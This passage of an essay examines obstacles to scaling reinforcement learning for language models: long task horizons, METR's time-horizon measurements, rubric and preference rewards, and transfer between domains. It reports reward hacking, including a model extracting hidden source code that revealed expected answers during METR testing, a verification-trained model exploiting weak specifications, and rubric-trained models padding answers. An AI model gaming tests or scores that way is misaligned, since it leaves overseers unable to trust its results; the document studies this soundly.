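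Seohong Park, who works on these methods, doubts that they are ready for long tasks. *Q-learning is not yet scalable* puts their present limit at roughly 100 meaningful decisions. Each estimate is based partly on the one after it, so small biases add up over a long task. Park and his colleagues tested several standard methods of learning from recorded data on simulated robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps, such as moving cubes and guiding a humanoid through a maze. They supplied up to a billion examples, about 1,000 times the usual amount, and made sure the data contained what the robot needed. None of the methods solved all the tasks, and larger models and longer training didn't help.

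Shortening the horizon was the only remedy that consistently worked. Examples include updating estimates across several steps at a time and having one part of the system set nearby goals for another. Park thinks most such methods reduce the problem by a constant factor without solving it. He remains optimistic that researchers will find a better algorithm, possibly one that practises inside a learned simulator.

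His results matter most for work that takes months in the real world. Developers of language models can mostly avoid Q-learning because they can generate as many fresh attempts as they can pay for. A robot or a business produces new attempts slowly, so it has much more to gain from reusing old ones.

### Practising on results that are already known

Late feedback is less of a problem when the outcome is already known. To train a model to forecast, a developer can show it what people knew on a past date, ask it to predict what happened next and score the prediction at once, whereas a person making a live forecast has to wait for the outcome.

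The start-up launches in *PHBench* could serve this purpose, since enough time has passed to see which companies raised a Series A round. A model could read each launch page, estimate the chance of success and receive its score in seconds. The model's training text would have to end before the outcomes, or the model might remember them. The test questions would also have to come from a later period than the training questions, or the model could benefit from having learned which kinds of company did well that year.

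This removes the delay but can't add to the historical record. Of the 67,292 launches, 528 led to a Series A round. By the formula above, each outcome provides about 0.07 bits on average, for a total of about 4,500 bits. On Ord's figures, 1,500 tokens of pretraining provide as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a bit about which companies succeed is more useful to an investor than a bit about word choice. Even so, a developer could use up the whole record in an afternoon and then have to wait for new launches.

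A model might learn to recognise promising launches and still be poor at deciding what to build, because the records leave out the products that founders rejected.

### What METR's measurements can and can't test

If training costs rise steeply with task length, extending models to longer tasks should be hard. The best-known measurements of how long a task models can complete come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 (3.5 in METR's own table), 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In May 2026,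 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

Task length increased 180-fold in just under three years, from four minutes to 12 hours. At the rates that Astral Codex Ten cites, the hardware behind the largest training runs grew about 40-fold over the same period, and effective computation grew about 1,000-fold. The increase in task length would therefore have been possible even if the effective computation needed for training rose in strict proportion to task length.

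The comparison is crude, partly because task length differs from effective horizon length. A model could learn to do a 12-hour task mainly from next-token prediction and much shorter exercises. METR's results, which show that models can already do tasks that take people hours, therefore don't prove that a horizon of seconds is too short for AGI, although Astral Codex Ten treats them as proof. Measuring the effective horizon would require knowing how much of the training used long tasks, which AI companies seldom publish.

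The latest measurements are also much less precise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, explains that it has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they would take a person. The best models also complete nearly all of the tasks, which makes it hard to tell them apart. She still took the result seriously. In January, she had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

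Cheating also made the results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts. In September, METR (2026) based its capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that progress is fast and increasingly hard to measure.

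AI agents looked worse at sustained work in an earlier METR study of the same training contest without the limited budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR compared what people and AI agents spend to achieve the same improvement. People needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had up to $10,000 each and started from a version that people had already improved many times. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The best model was better value than people only for budgets up to about $3,300. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

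METR's time-horizon tasks also come from software, and Lee points out that they are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, so curricula and partial credit should work better on them than on other long tasks. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He says OpenAI's horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. These records have their own bias, because employees choose which jobs to hand over and may try harder ones as the models improve. But they include the unclear requests and changing goals that METR's tasks leave out, so Naam's finding may be due as much to how hard the work is to specify and score as to how long it takes.

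## Whether unclear goals can be turned into rewards

Shorter tasks, faster feedback and more attempts don't make an unclear goal easier to score. A developer that lacks examples can have a model try a task thousands of times and keep the attempts that work. But if the score is wrong, more attempts mostly create more chances to find an answer that scores well without meeting the goal.

### How selection comes to favour a flaw

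Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once it is made a target. It applies to training because training makes a model do more of whatever scores highest. Suppose a model writes business plans and a judge marks them out of ten. On average, 89 plans in every 100 are ordinary and worth 5, and ten are good and worth 8. The judge marks these correctly. The remaining plan is worth only 2, but the judge gives it 10 because it cites an invented market survey. The developer generates several plans and keeps the one with the highest mark.

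| Plans to choose from | Average mark of the chosen plan | Average true worth | Chance that it cites an invented survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 1% |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 10% |
| 100 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 | nearly 100% |

This judge scores 99 plans in 100 correctly, and choosing the highest-scoring of ten plans works well. But choosing the highest-scoring of 100 gives a worse plan than picking one at random, even though the winning score keeps rising as the number of plans grows. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness because each round makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so a trick that starts in one plan in 100 can end up in most of them.

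Random errors do much less harm. If the judge's errors were independent of quality and both followed bell curves of the same width, about half of any gain in the mark would be real, and choosing from more plans would always help. The damage comes from errors that a model can learn to cause. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two kinds of error:

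score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias might favor long answers, flattery, or claims of success within the answer itself. In this account, reward hacking means that training increases the bias while true quality stays level or falls.

Researchers can't observe true quality directly, so they look for signs of it. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers with both the judge used in training and a stronger model from another family. A judge that is too generous by a constant amount wouldn't widen the gap between the two sets of scores, so a growing gap suggests reward hacking, although the stronger model can still be wrong.

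### Learning the score from preferences

One way to score work that nobody can define is to ask people which of two answers they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score *r*. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

−ln σ(*r*<sub>preferred</sub> − *r*<sub>other</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

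If the reward model scores the preferred answer two points above the other, it has predicted the choice with 88% confidence and the penalty is 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer two points below, the penalty is 2.13, so training changes the model much more. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score new answers without people having to judge them.

The comparisons record what people liked when they read the answers. That is close to the real goal for a joke, but for a business plan, training on these preferences may reward persuasive writing more than good judgement. *RubricArmor* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that training against a learned reward model eventually lowers the score from a more trusted one. Developers can reduce the problem by combining several reward models, since an answer that one model scores too highly may not get a high score from the rest.

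### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric reward breaks the judgement into parts. A model checks the answer against each criterion, recording *s<sub>i</sub>* = 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*

People can read a rubric's criteria and see why an answer scored well, which they can't easily do with a reward model. But the judge may apply a criterion wrongly, or the rubric may leave out something important.

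Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI studied these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small open model on medical and science questions, then had three frontier models from different companies recheck the training judge's decisions. When the judge was GPT-4o-mini, an old, cheap model, it often gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

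The stronger judge did not fix the gaps in the rubrics. In medicine, the frontier models chose the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% for being correct or avoiding faults. This imbalance may explain the result, since rubric writers can easily list facts an answer should mention but cannot list every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational.

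They also found a warning sign that takes little compute to measure. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks while the model is learning what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the frontier models' scores. The weak judge's own scores kept rising after that peak.

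*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that training on rubrics can make answers worse because of how rubrics add up points. In a medical rubric, a correct decision about whether to call an ambulance may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to produce. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria for each answer. Its ordinary rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

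The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the change from paraphrasing an answer.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also cancels a group's credit if the answer has certain faults, such as delaying urgent care, and it raised the physician-criteria score to 36.8. That is still far below the untrained model's 54.1, though the untrained model gave cautious answers that left out much of what the ordinary rubric required.

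Rubric training sometimes has better results than this. In the same study, two model judges that weren't shown a rubric preferred the trained model in nearly every comparison of writing. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports small gains for a system that looks up documents before answering. Adding a rubric based on expert judgement raised the system's rating from 0.637 to 0.648, on a scale from 0 to 1, with one judge that didn't use a rubric. A second judge's rating also rose.

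Better rubrics might help, and models may be able to write some of them. In a blind comparison for *FinAutoRubric* (2026), financial analysts judged machine-written and expert-written rubrics for 45 research questions, and every analyst preferred the machine-written ones overall. Writing rubrics for law looks harder. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), having models write a short rubric before comparing two legal answers did not consistently improve their choices, probably because the rubrics were too generic. These tests measure rubric quality, but a rubric that looks good to an analyst may still be easy to exploit in training.

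### Combining a checker with a judge

When a program can check part of the work, a developer can use the judge only for the rest. At Meta, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. They first collected 750 answers to problems on which checkers often fail, for example because a correct answer can take several forms. The best rule-based checker accepted 68% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A reward model with a lenient threshold accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

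Their method uses the checker to divide the attempts into accepted and rejected groups, then uses the reward model to rank the attempts within each group. When the score ranges are set narrowly, rejected attempts earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a persuasive wrong answer can't outscore one that the checker accepts. When the checker rejects every attempt, the K2 team's method gives the model nothing to learn from, but this one can still favour the attempts that look closest to correct. This method also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

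Tao and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 problems that were easy to check and, separately, on 2,000 that were hard to check. The table shows average test scores. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 on the easy-to-check tests and 47.1 on the hard-to-check tests.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Checker only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
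| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |

The combination did best every time, but its best score on hard-to-check problems came from training on easy-to-check ones. Training on hard-to-check problems helped much less. That is encouraging if skills spread from checkable work to other work, but these problems are still mathematics, and each has a reference answer. Their goal is clear, and they are hard to check because of how people write the answers. In a company's financial plan, a program could confirm that the columns add up, but the judge would have to assess every assumption about customers and prices.

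### Adding criteria gradually

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, a task where a checker is no help. The model writes eight stories for each prompt. A frozen copy of the model compares them in pairs on one criterion, such as plot coherence, and each story's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Every 100 training steps, the researchers add another criterion. The newest gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria each older one counts for an eighth.

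They chose 100 steps after training separate models on one criterion each. Each model's stories kept improving on its criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined, much as in the business plan example. Adding a new criterion at that point changes the target before the model has learned to exploit it.

GPT-5.2 preferred the resulting stories to the untrained model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for ordinary training on a fixed rubric. Most of the improvement came from comparing stories instead of scoring them one at a time. Using comparisons with all the criteria present from the start reached 69.6%, while adding the criteria gradually but scoring stories individually reached 55.7%. Three random orders of the criteria did at least as well as the chosen one, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on teaching the easy criteria first. The results were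 weaker on a different writing benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model 59.2% of the time but gave it a slightly lower rubric score than the untrained one.

Motwani and colleagues also trained the model on medical conversations, using 13 general criteria. Its HealthBench score rose by 14.6%, and by 25.4% on a part of the benchmark whose criteria several medical professionals had validated. This is hard to reconcile with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, in which the same small model got much worse by the physicians' standards. The two studies used different methods and tests. Motwani and colleagues also built their training criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, so some of their gain may come from training on much the same criteria as the test.

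### When judging is no easier than doing

These methods assume that a model can recognise better answers than it usually produces. In the same way, many people can tell that a film is dull without being able to direct a good one. Davidson relies on a similar idea when he argues that AI systems could create better data than people have.

Motwani and colleagues define the gap as *V<sub>N</sub>* − *G*, where *G* is the average quality of a single answer and *V<sub>N</sub>* is the average quality of the answer that the model picks from *N* of its own. For fiction, the gap was positive even when the model had only two stories to choose from. It grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model twice the size. But GPT-5.2 judged which stories were better, so the result mainly shows that a small model's preferences agree with a larger model's.

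The assumption fails when the answer doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. A judge can spot a mistake in a product plan's arithmetic, but whether customers will buy the product depends on preferences that may not be recorded anywhere. If they aren't, a judge asked to pick the best of 1,000 plans will pick the one that looks most like a good plan, whether or not customers would buy the product.

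It can also fail when judging the work takes as much knowledge as doing it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two strong models compare, without a rubric, a model's science answers from before and after training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the answer from before training in about 1% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in about 90%. At least one of them was a poor judge of which answers were better, and a developer using only one judge would not have noticed the problem.

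Even experts have no shared standard for judging some work. Motwani and colleagues cite research in which expert readers of creative writing agreed at a level of about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer can still train a model on such judgements, but has to decide whose taste it should learn.

### Tests and proofs can reward the wrong thing too

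A formal proof removes the judge's errors, but somebody still has to decide what to prove. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that a program meets a written specification for every permitted input. A verified program received a reward of 1, a program that compiled but failed verification received 0.1, and anything else received 0. The average reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

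Tan found in the logs that the model had often passed verification without really solving the problem. In a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned zero. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. Tan had already blocked the obvious ways to cheat, such as changing the specification or switching off verification. The verifier worked correctly in both cases, but the specifications were flawed.

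Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a wider collection of 2,334 tasks, and kept the 1,149 whose specifications were reasonably faithful and did not reveal too much of the answer. In a new run on these tasks, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The fall doesn't measure how much of the first result was cheating, because the filter also removed easy tasks and Tan had inspected the logs of only five tasks. A larger model that could see the verifier's error messages and try up to four times did better, producing verified solutions to 31% of unseen tasks after training, compared with 5% before. Better specifications made the reward a more accurate measure of success but also made it rarer, which leaves a model less to learn from.

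Ordinary software tests cover even less of what people want. SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, runs two sets of tests on each bug fix. Epoch AI explains that one set checks whether the bug is fixed, and the other checks whether the fix broke anything that worked before. Neither checks whether other programmers could read and maintain the code.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, along with human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, their approval rate for the AI fixes averaged 24 percentage points below the models' score on the benchmark's tests. They would have rejected roughly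 half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, some for poor style and others because they broke other code or failed to fix the bug.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the fix. Better prompting might also have solved many of the problems, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. But a developer that used these tests as a reward would have given the rejected fixes the full reward. It could add a rubric for readable code, but that would bring back the weaknesses of a judge.

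Tests can also reject good work. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports on an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

### What happened in mathematics

Progress has been fast in mathematics, where goals are easier to state and answers easier to check. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first was on the original 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43.

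Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) was part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Scoring in mathematics can therefore be quite faulty too, but mathematicians can find a wrong answer and agree on the right one, which nobody could do for a list of the best business strategies.

Models have also made rapid progress on formal proofs, which a program such as Lean checks step by step. Tan notes that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal level in 2025. People still have to state the goal correctly. In one project, a team of expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of a key theorem into Lean.

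Clear rewards are probably not the only reason for this progress, since mathematics also has quick feedback and plenty of text to learn from. Lean also cannot check many parts of a mathematician's job. It can confirm that a theorem is true but not that the theorem was worth proving, so choosing good problems has an unclear goal, as choosing good experiments does.

### What human experts think of the results

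The best evidence that people, not just model judges, can prefer the results of rubric training comes from fiction. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained and untrained models, in random order. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, compared with 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's story at a similar rate, 73.9%, which suggests that a model can be a reasonable judge of short stories.

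But the comparison was with a small untrained model, and beating it is much easier than writing as well as a good author. The annotators also didn't compare the stories with those of a model trained on a fixed rubric, so the evidence that gradual criteria work better comes only from model judges. And short stories suit this kind of training unusually well, because a reader can judge a whole story in a few minutes.

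For strategy and professional work, the evidence is much weaker. In *FinAutoRubric*, financial analysts assessed the rubrics, not the work of a model trained on them. Physicians wrote the criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but a model did the marking, and ordinary rubric training made the marks worse. A more convincing test would have lawyers or consultants compare a model's work from before and after rubric training without knowing which was which. Their verdict would mean a lot for a legal contract but less for a product plan, because even an expert's approval of a plan is only a forecast of how the product will sell.

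## Whether training in one domain helps in others

A developer that can't score product choices could still train a model on work it can score and hope that the skill carries over. If transfer is strong, a domain with few examples needs little data of its own, because the model has already learned most of the necessary skills from programming and mathematics. If transfer is weak, someone has to supply separate tasks and rewards for each kind of work.

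### How to measure transfer

To measure transfer, researchers train a model on one family of tasks and test it on another that it wasn't trained on. They also need to know how much the same amount of training on the second family would have helped. Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of accounting tasks. After practising on 1,000 programming tasks it completes 36%, while another copy that practised on 1,000 accounting tasks completes 50%. Programming gave the model 6 of the 20 points it could have gained from direct practice, so the transfer was 30%. At 100% transfer, accounting would need no training data of its own. Transfer can also be negative, because training on one subject can make a model worse at another.

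Whether training in one domain helps in another depends heavily on how different the two are. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) distinguish two cases. A model that learns to shop on Amazon and then shops on eBay faces a slightly different version of the same task, while a model that goes from shopping to mathematics faces different tools and goals. According to the study, much of the evidence that reinforcement learning (RL) generalises comes from the first case. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) similarly notes that researchers mostly test RL-trained agents on tasks like those in training.

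A higher benchmark score isn't enough to show transfer. If a new model does better on a legal benchmark, its programming skill may have carried over, or its developer may have bought thousands of legal tasks to train it on, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Searching the training data for copied test questions doesn't resolve this, because training tasks can be of the same kind as the test questions without sharing any text with them.

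### Why RL might give depth without breadth

Toby Ord gives a reason to expect weak transfer in his October 2025 article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, models learned about thousands of extra subjects, such as fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics, for every one developers had in mind. A better score on one subject was therefore a sign of improvement on subjects nobody had tested, and the public kept finding abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that OpenAI hadn't known about.

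Reinforcement learning gives a model far less information than pretraining does for the same amount of computation, and that information comes from tasks the developer chooses. Ord suspects that this doesn't limit how good the model becomes at those tasks, but that it reduces how much the model improves at others. On this view, success at mathematical olympiads and software engineering is weaker evidence of ability at other work than it would have been in the pretraining era, because AI companies picked those subjects for extra training.

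His historical examples come from DeepMind. Its Atari system learned to play individual video games far better than people, and the company hoped that practice on one game would help with the next, but it usually made the next one harder to learn. DeepMind ended up with a general method for training specialists. The same thing happened with board games, where a program with superhuman skill at Go could not play tic-tac-toe. Davidson relies on this distinction between the method and the systems it trains when he expects a learning algorithm to transfer even if a trained network doesn't.

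The examples are weaker evidence about language models, because the game-playing systems had no broad pretraining. A language model's training data already covers accounting, law and most other trades, so training it to check its own work in one subject might help it use what it learned about another. Ord presents his view as a hypothesis, and it is hard to test from outside for the same reason that benchmark scores are hard to interpret.

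### The comparison with GPT-2

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects RL to generalize once developers train models on a broad enough range of tasks. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why companies pay to teach models particular programs such as Slack if those models will soon learn on the job as people do. Amodei replied that Anthropic doesn't aim to cover every skill with RL, just as nobody tried to show a model every possible sentence in pretraining.

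Amodei based this on what he saw at OpenAI. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of text, mostly fan fiction as he remembers it, and improving on that text helped little with other kinds. GPT-2 trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, which covered far more subjects, and it began to do tasks it had not been trained on. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, roughly performing a linear regression. Amodei thinks RL is partway through the same change, having started with mathematics competitions, then spread to code and later to many other tasks. Mechanize's founders make much the same forecast.

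Patel objected that Amodei seemed more confident about tasks that a program can check, which would be odd if skills carried over to other tasks. Amodei answered, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He gave no measurements to support this. He put a 90% chance on AI reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His one basic doubt concerned work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He worries that models could master every checkable task and carry many of those skills over to other work, but not enough to master all of it.

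Amodei has seen unpublished results, though he also runs a company that benefits if people believe him. He reported that scores rise steadily with more training, both in mathematics contests and on a wide variety of other RL tasks. That shows RL works on the tasks developers train on, and Ord would agree.

The comparison with GPT-2 also leaves out how much more effort it takes to get breadth in RL. OpenAI gave GPT-2 its breadth by downloading text that people had already written. For RL, somebody has to build each environment and decide how to score it, which is hardest in the domains where transfer would be most useful. Still, Ord and Amodei could both be right, because RL on a few subjects might produce specialists while RL on thousands produces something more general. A developer could test this with a much larger experiment than those published so far. The developer would leave one kind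 of work out of training, train copies of a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 other kinds, and check whether performance on the omitted kind keeps rising.

### Practice on similar computer work

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, trained open models on 1,170 synthetic tasks in seven areas: software engineering, data engineering, AI research, mathematics and operations research, security, computing infrastructure, and quantum computing. For each task, a program generates a complete and correct set of hidden records, such as the customers, products and sales of an imaginary retailer. It writes these records to ordinary files, then damages the files in known ways, for example by removing or duplicating entries. The model has to repair the files and build what the instructions ask for. Because the correct version exists, another program can score each stage of the work as well as the final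 result.

The TEV team designed its training tasks around the same seven areas as the computing and mathematics section of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, so gains on that section aren't evidence of transfer. After training, a model with 27 billion weights fully solved 16% of the section's tasks per attempt, up from 12%, and solved 28% at least once in five attempts, up from 17%. Terminal-Bench, a series of separate benchmarks for work at a computer's command line, is a more relevant test of transfer. The table shows the share of tasks solved per attempt.

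| Test | Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, computing and mathematics | 18 | 4% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, computing and mathematics | 22 | 9% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 76.4% | 79.4% |

These gains are real but modest. On each of the two smaller sets, the model solved about one more task per run than before. It solved none of the tasks in the operations category before or after training. The team also trained a 320-billion-weight model, which went from 29% to 37% on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts stayed at 56%, so on that test the training mainly made it more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do.

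The training tasks were also similar to the test tasks. In both, the model worked with files through a command line, mostly on programming and data. The team found no eight-word sequence shared between its training tasks and the tests, which rules out copied questions but not similar ones. Without another model trained directly on tasks like Terminal-Bench's for comparison, it is impossible to say what share of the available gain carried over.

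In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a simulated customer-support organisation with more than 2,500 records and 23 software tools. They work for Surge, which builds such environments and so has an interest in showing that they teach general skills. One pass through the training tasks raised the model's pass rate on unseen tasks in the same organisation from 25.4% to 36.8%. On tests outside that organisation, the model gained 4.5% at making several software calls at once, 6.8% on a broad test of tool use and 7.4% on simulated customer service for a shop, which was the test closest to its training.

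Even transfer between closely related skills could save developers a lot of money. Suppose a thousand skills would cost $5.6 billion to teach separately. If they fell into 50 groups, and training on one skill in each group were enough to teach the rest, the cost would fall to $280 million. But a developer would still need to know how to score at least one skill in every group.

### From mathematics and code to other subjects

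Experiments with mathematics test transfer to less similar tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started with an open model with 14 billion weights that had only been pretrained. They trained one copy to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions to mathematics problems, and another by RL on the same problems, rewarding correct answers. They then tested both on mathematics, on other reasoning such as science, code and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The table shows average scores.

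| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

RL on mathematics alone raised all three averages, while imitation cut the last one by more than half. The published table lists 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 20 existing open models, where those trained with RL usually kept or improved their other abilities.

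This support for Amodei is weaker than it looks, because one benchmark, a planning test called ACPBench, accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in other reasoning. The RL copy's score on it went from 10.7% to 65.4%. A model fresh from pretraining often fails such tests because it doesn't answer in the required form, and practice on any question with a definite answer might fix that without teaching it to plan. The imitation copy improved about as much on the same test, which fits this explanation. The improvement in programming is stronger evidence that training in one domain helps in others, because RL on mathematics raised that score from 29.7% to 40.6%, whereas imitation lowered it to 21.9%.

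Huan and colleagues think RL does less damage because it changes the model less. RL strengthens answers that the model already writes sometimes, whereas imitation pushes it towards another model's wording. In their measurements on mathematics, RL moved the model's internal representations less than half as far as imitation did. But on the tasks that need little reasoning, where the results differed most, the two distances were nearly equal, at 36.9 for RL and 38.2 for imitation, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

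Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, avoided part of the problem by starting with a model that had already learned to reason step by step from DeepSeek-R1's answers. This model was much smaller, at 1.5 billion weights. They trained three copies by RL on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code, and one on knowledge-based questions from other subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics tests and lost 1.8 points across all other tests, although it improved at programming. Training on mathematics or code didn't help with a group of tests covering medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. The gap between trained and untrained subjects widened as training went on.

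The poor result for law and medicine is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because the copy that practised on knowledge questions also got worse at the knowledge tests, while improving at mathematics. *Breaking Barriers* takes this to mean that knowledge questions vary so much that practice on some doesn't help with others. It may also mean that so small a model can't learn much law from RL, whatever it practises on. In that case, its failure to benefit from mathematics is weak evidence about larger models.

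The same study compared 18 existing open models with the versions they started from. On average, RL raised scores by 2.9 points in the subjects the models trained on and lowered them by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied widely, though, with one model trained on code gaining about 24 points outside code and one trained on finance losing 28 outside finance. Some of this variation probably reflects how models present their answers. On a set of medical questions that call for yes, no or maybe, the finance model's score fell from 3.3% to 1.3%, both far below what guessing would score.

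Other experiments also show that transfer can be lopsided. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 problems at a time from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on other subjects interfered more with mathematics and science than with logic and puzzles. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on simple games soon stopped improving the model's play, yet its algebra score rose by 21.8% and its score on a set of cognitive puzzles by 13.1%. Practising a skill can apparently help a model with other tasks even if it never becomes good at that skill, although part of the gain could again come from a general improvement in how the model answers questions.

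These studies make it fairly plausible that training in mathematics helps with programming and vice versa, but whether training in either helps in professional subjects remains in doubt. The studies use small models, and most of their tests outside mathematics and code consist of short questions. A model could answer such questions about contract law correctly and still be bad at negotiating a contract.

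### From one simulated setting to another

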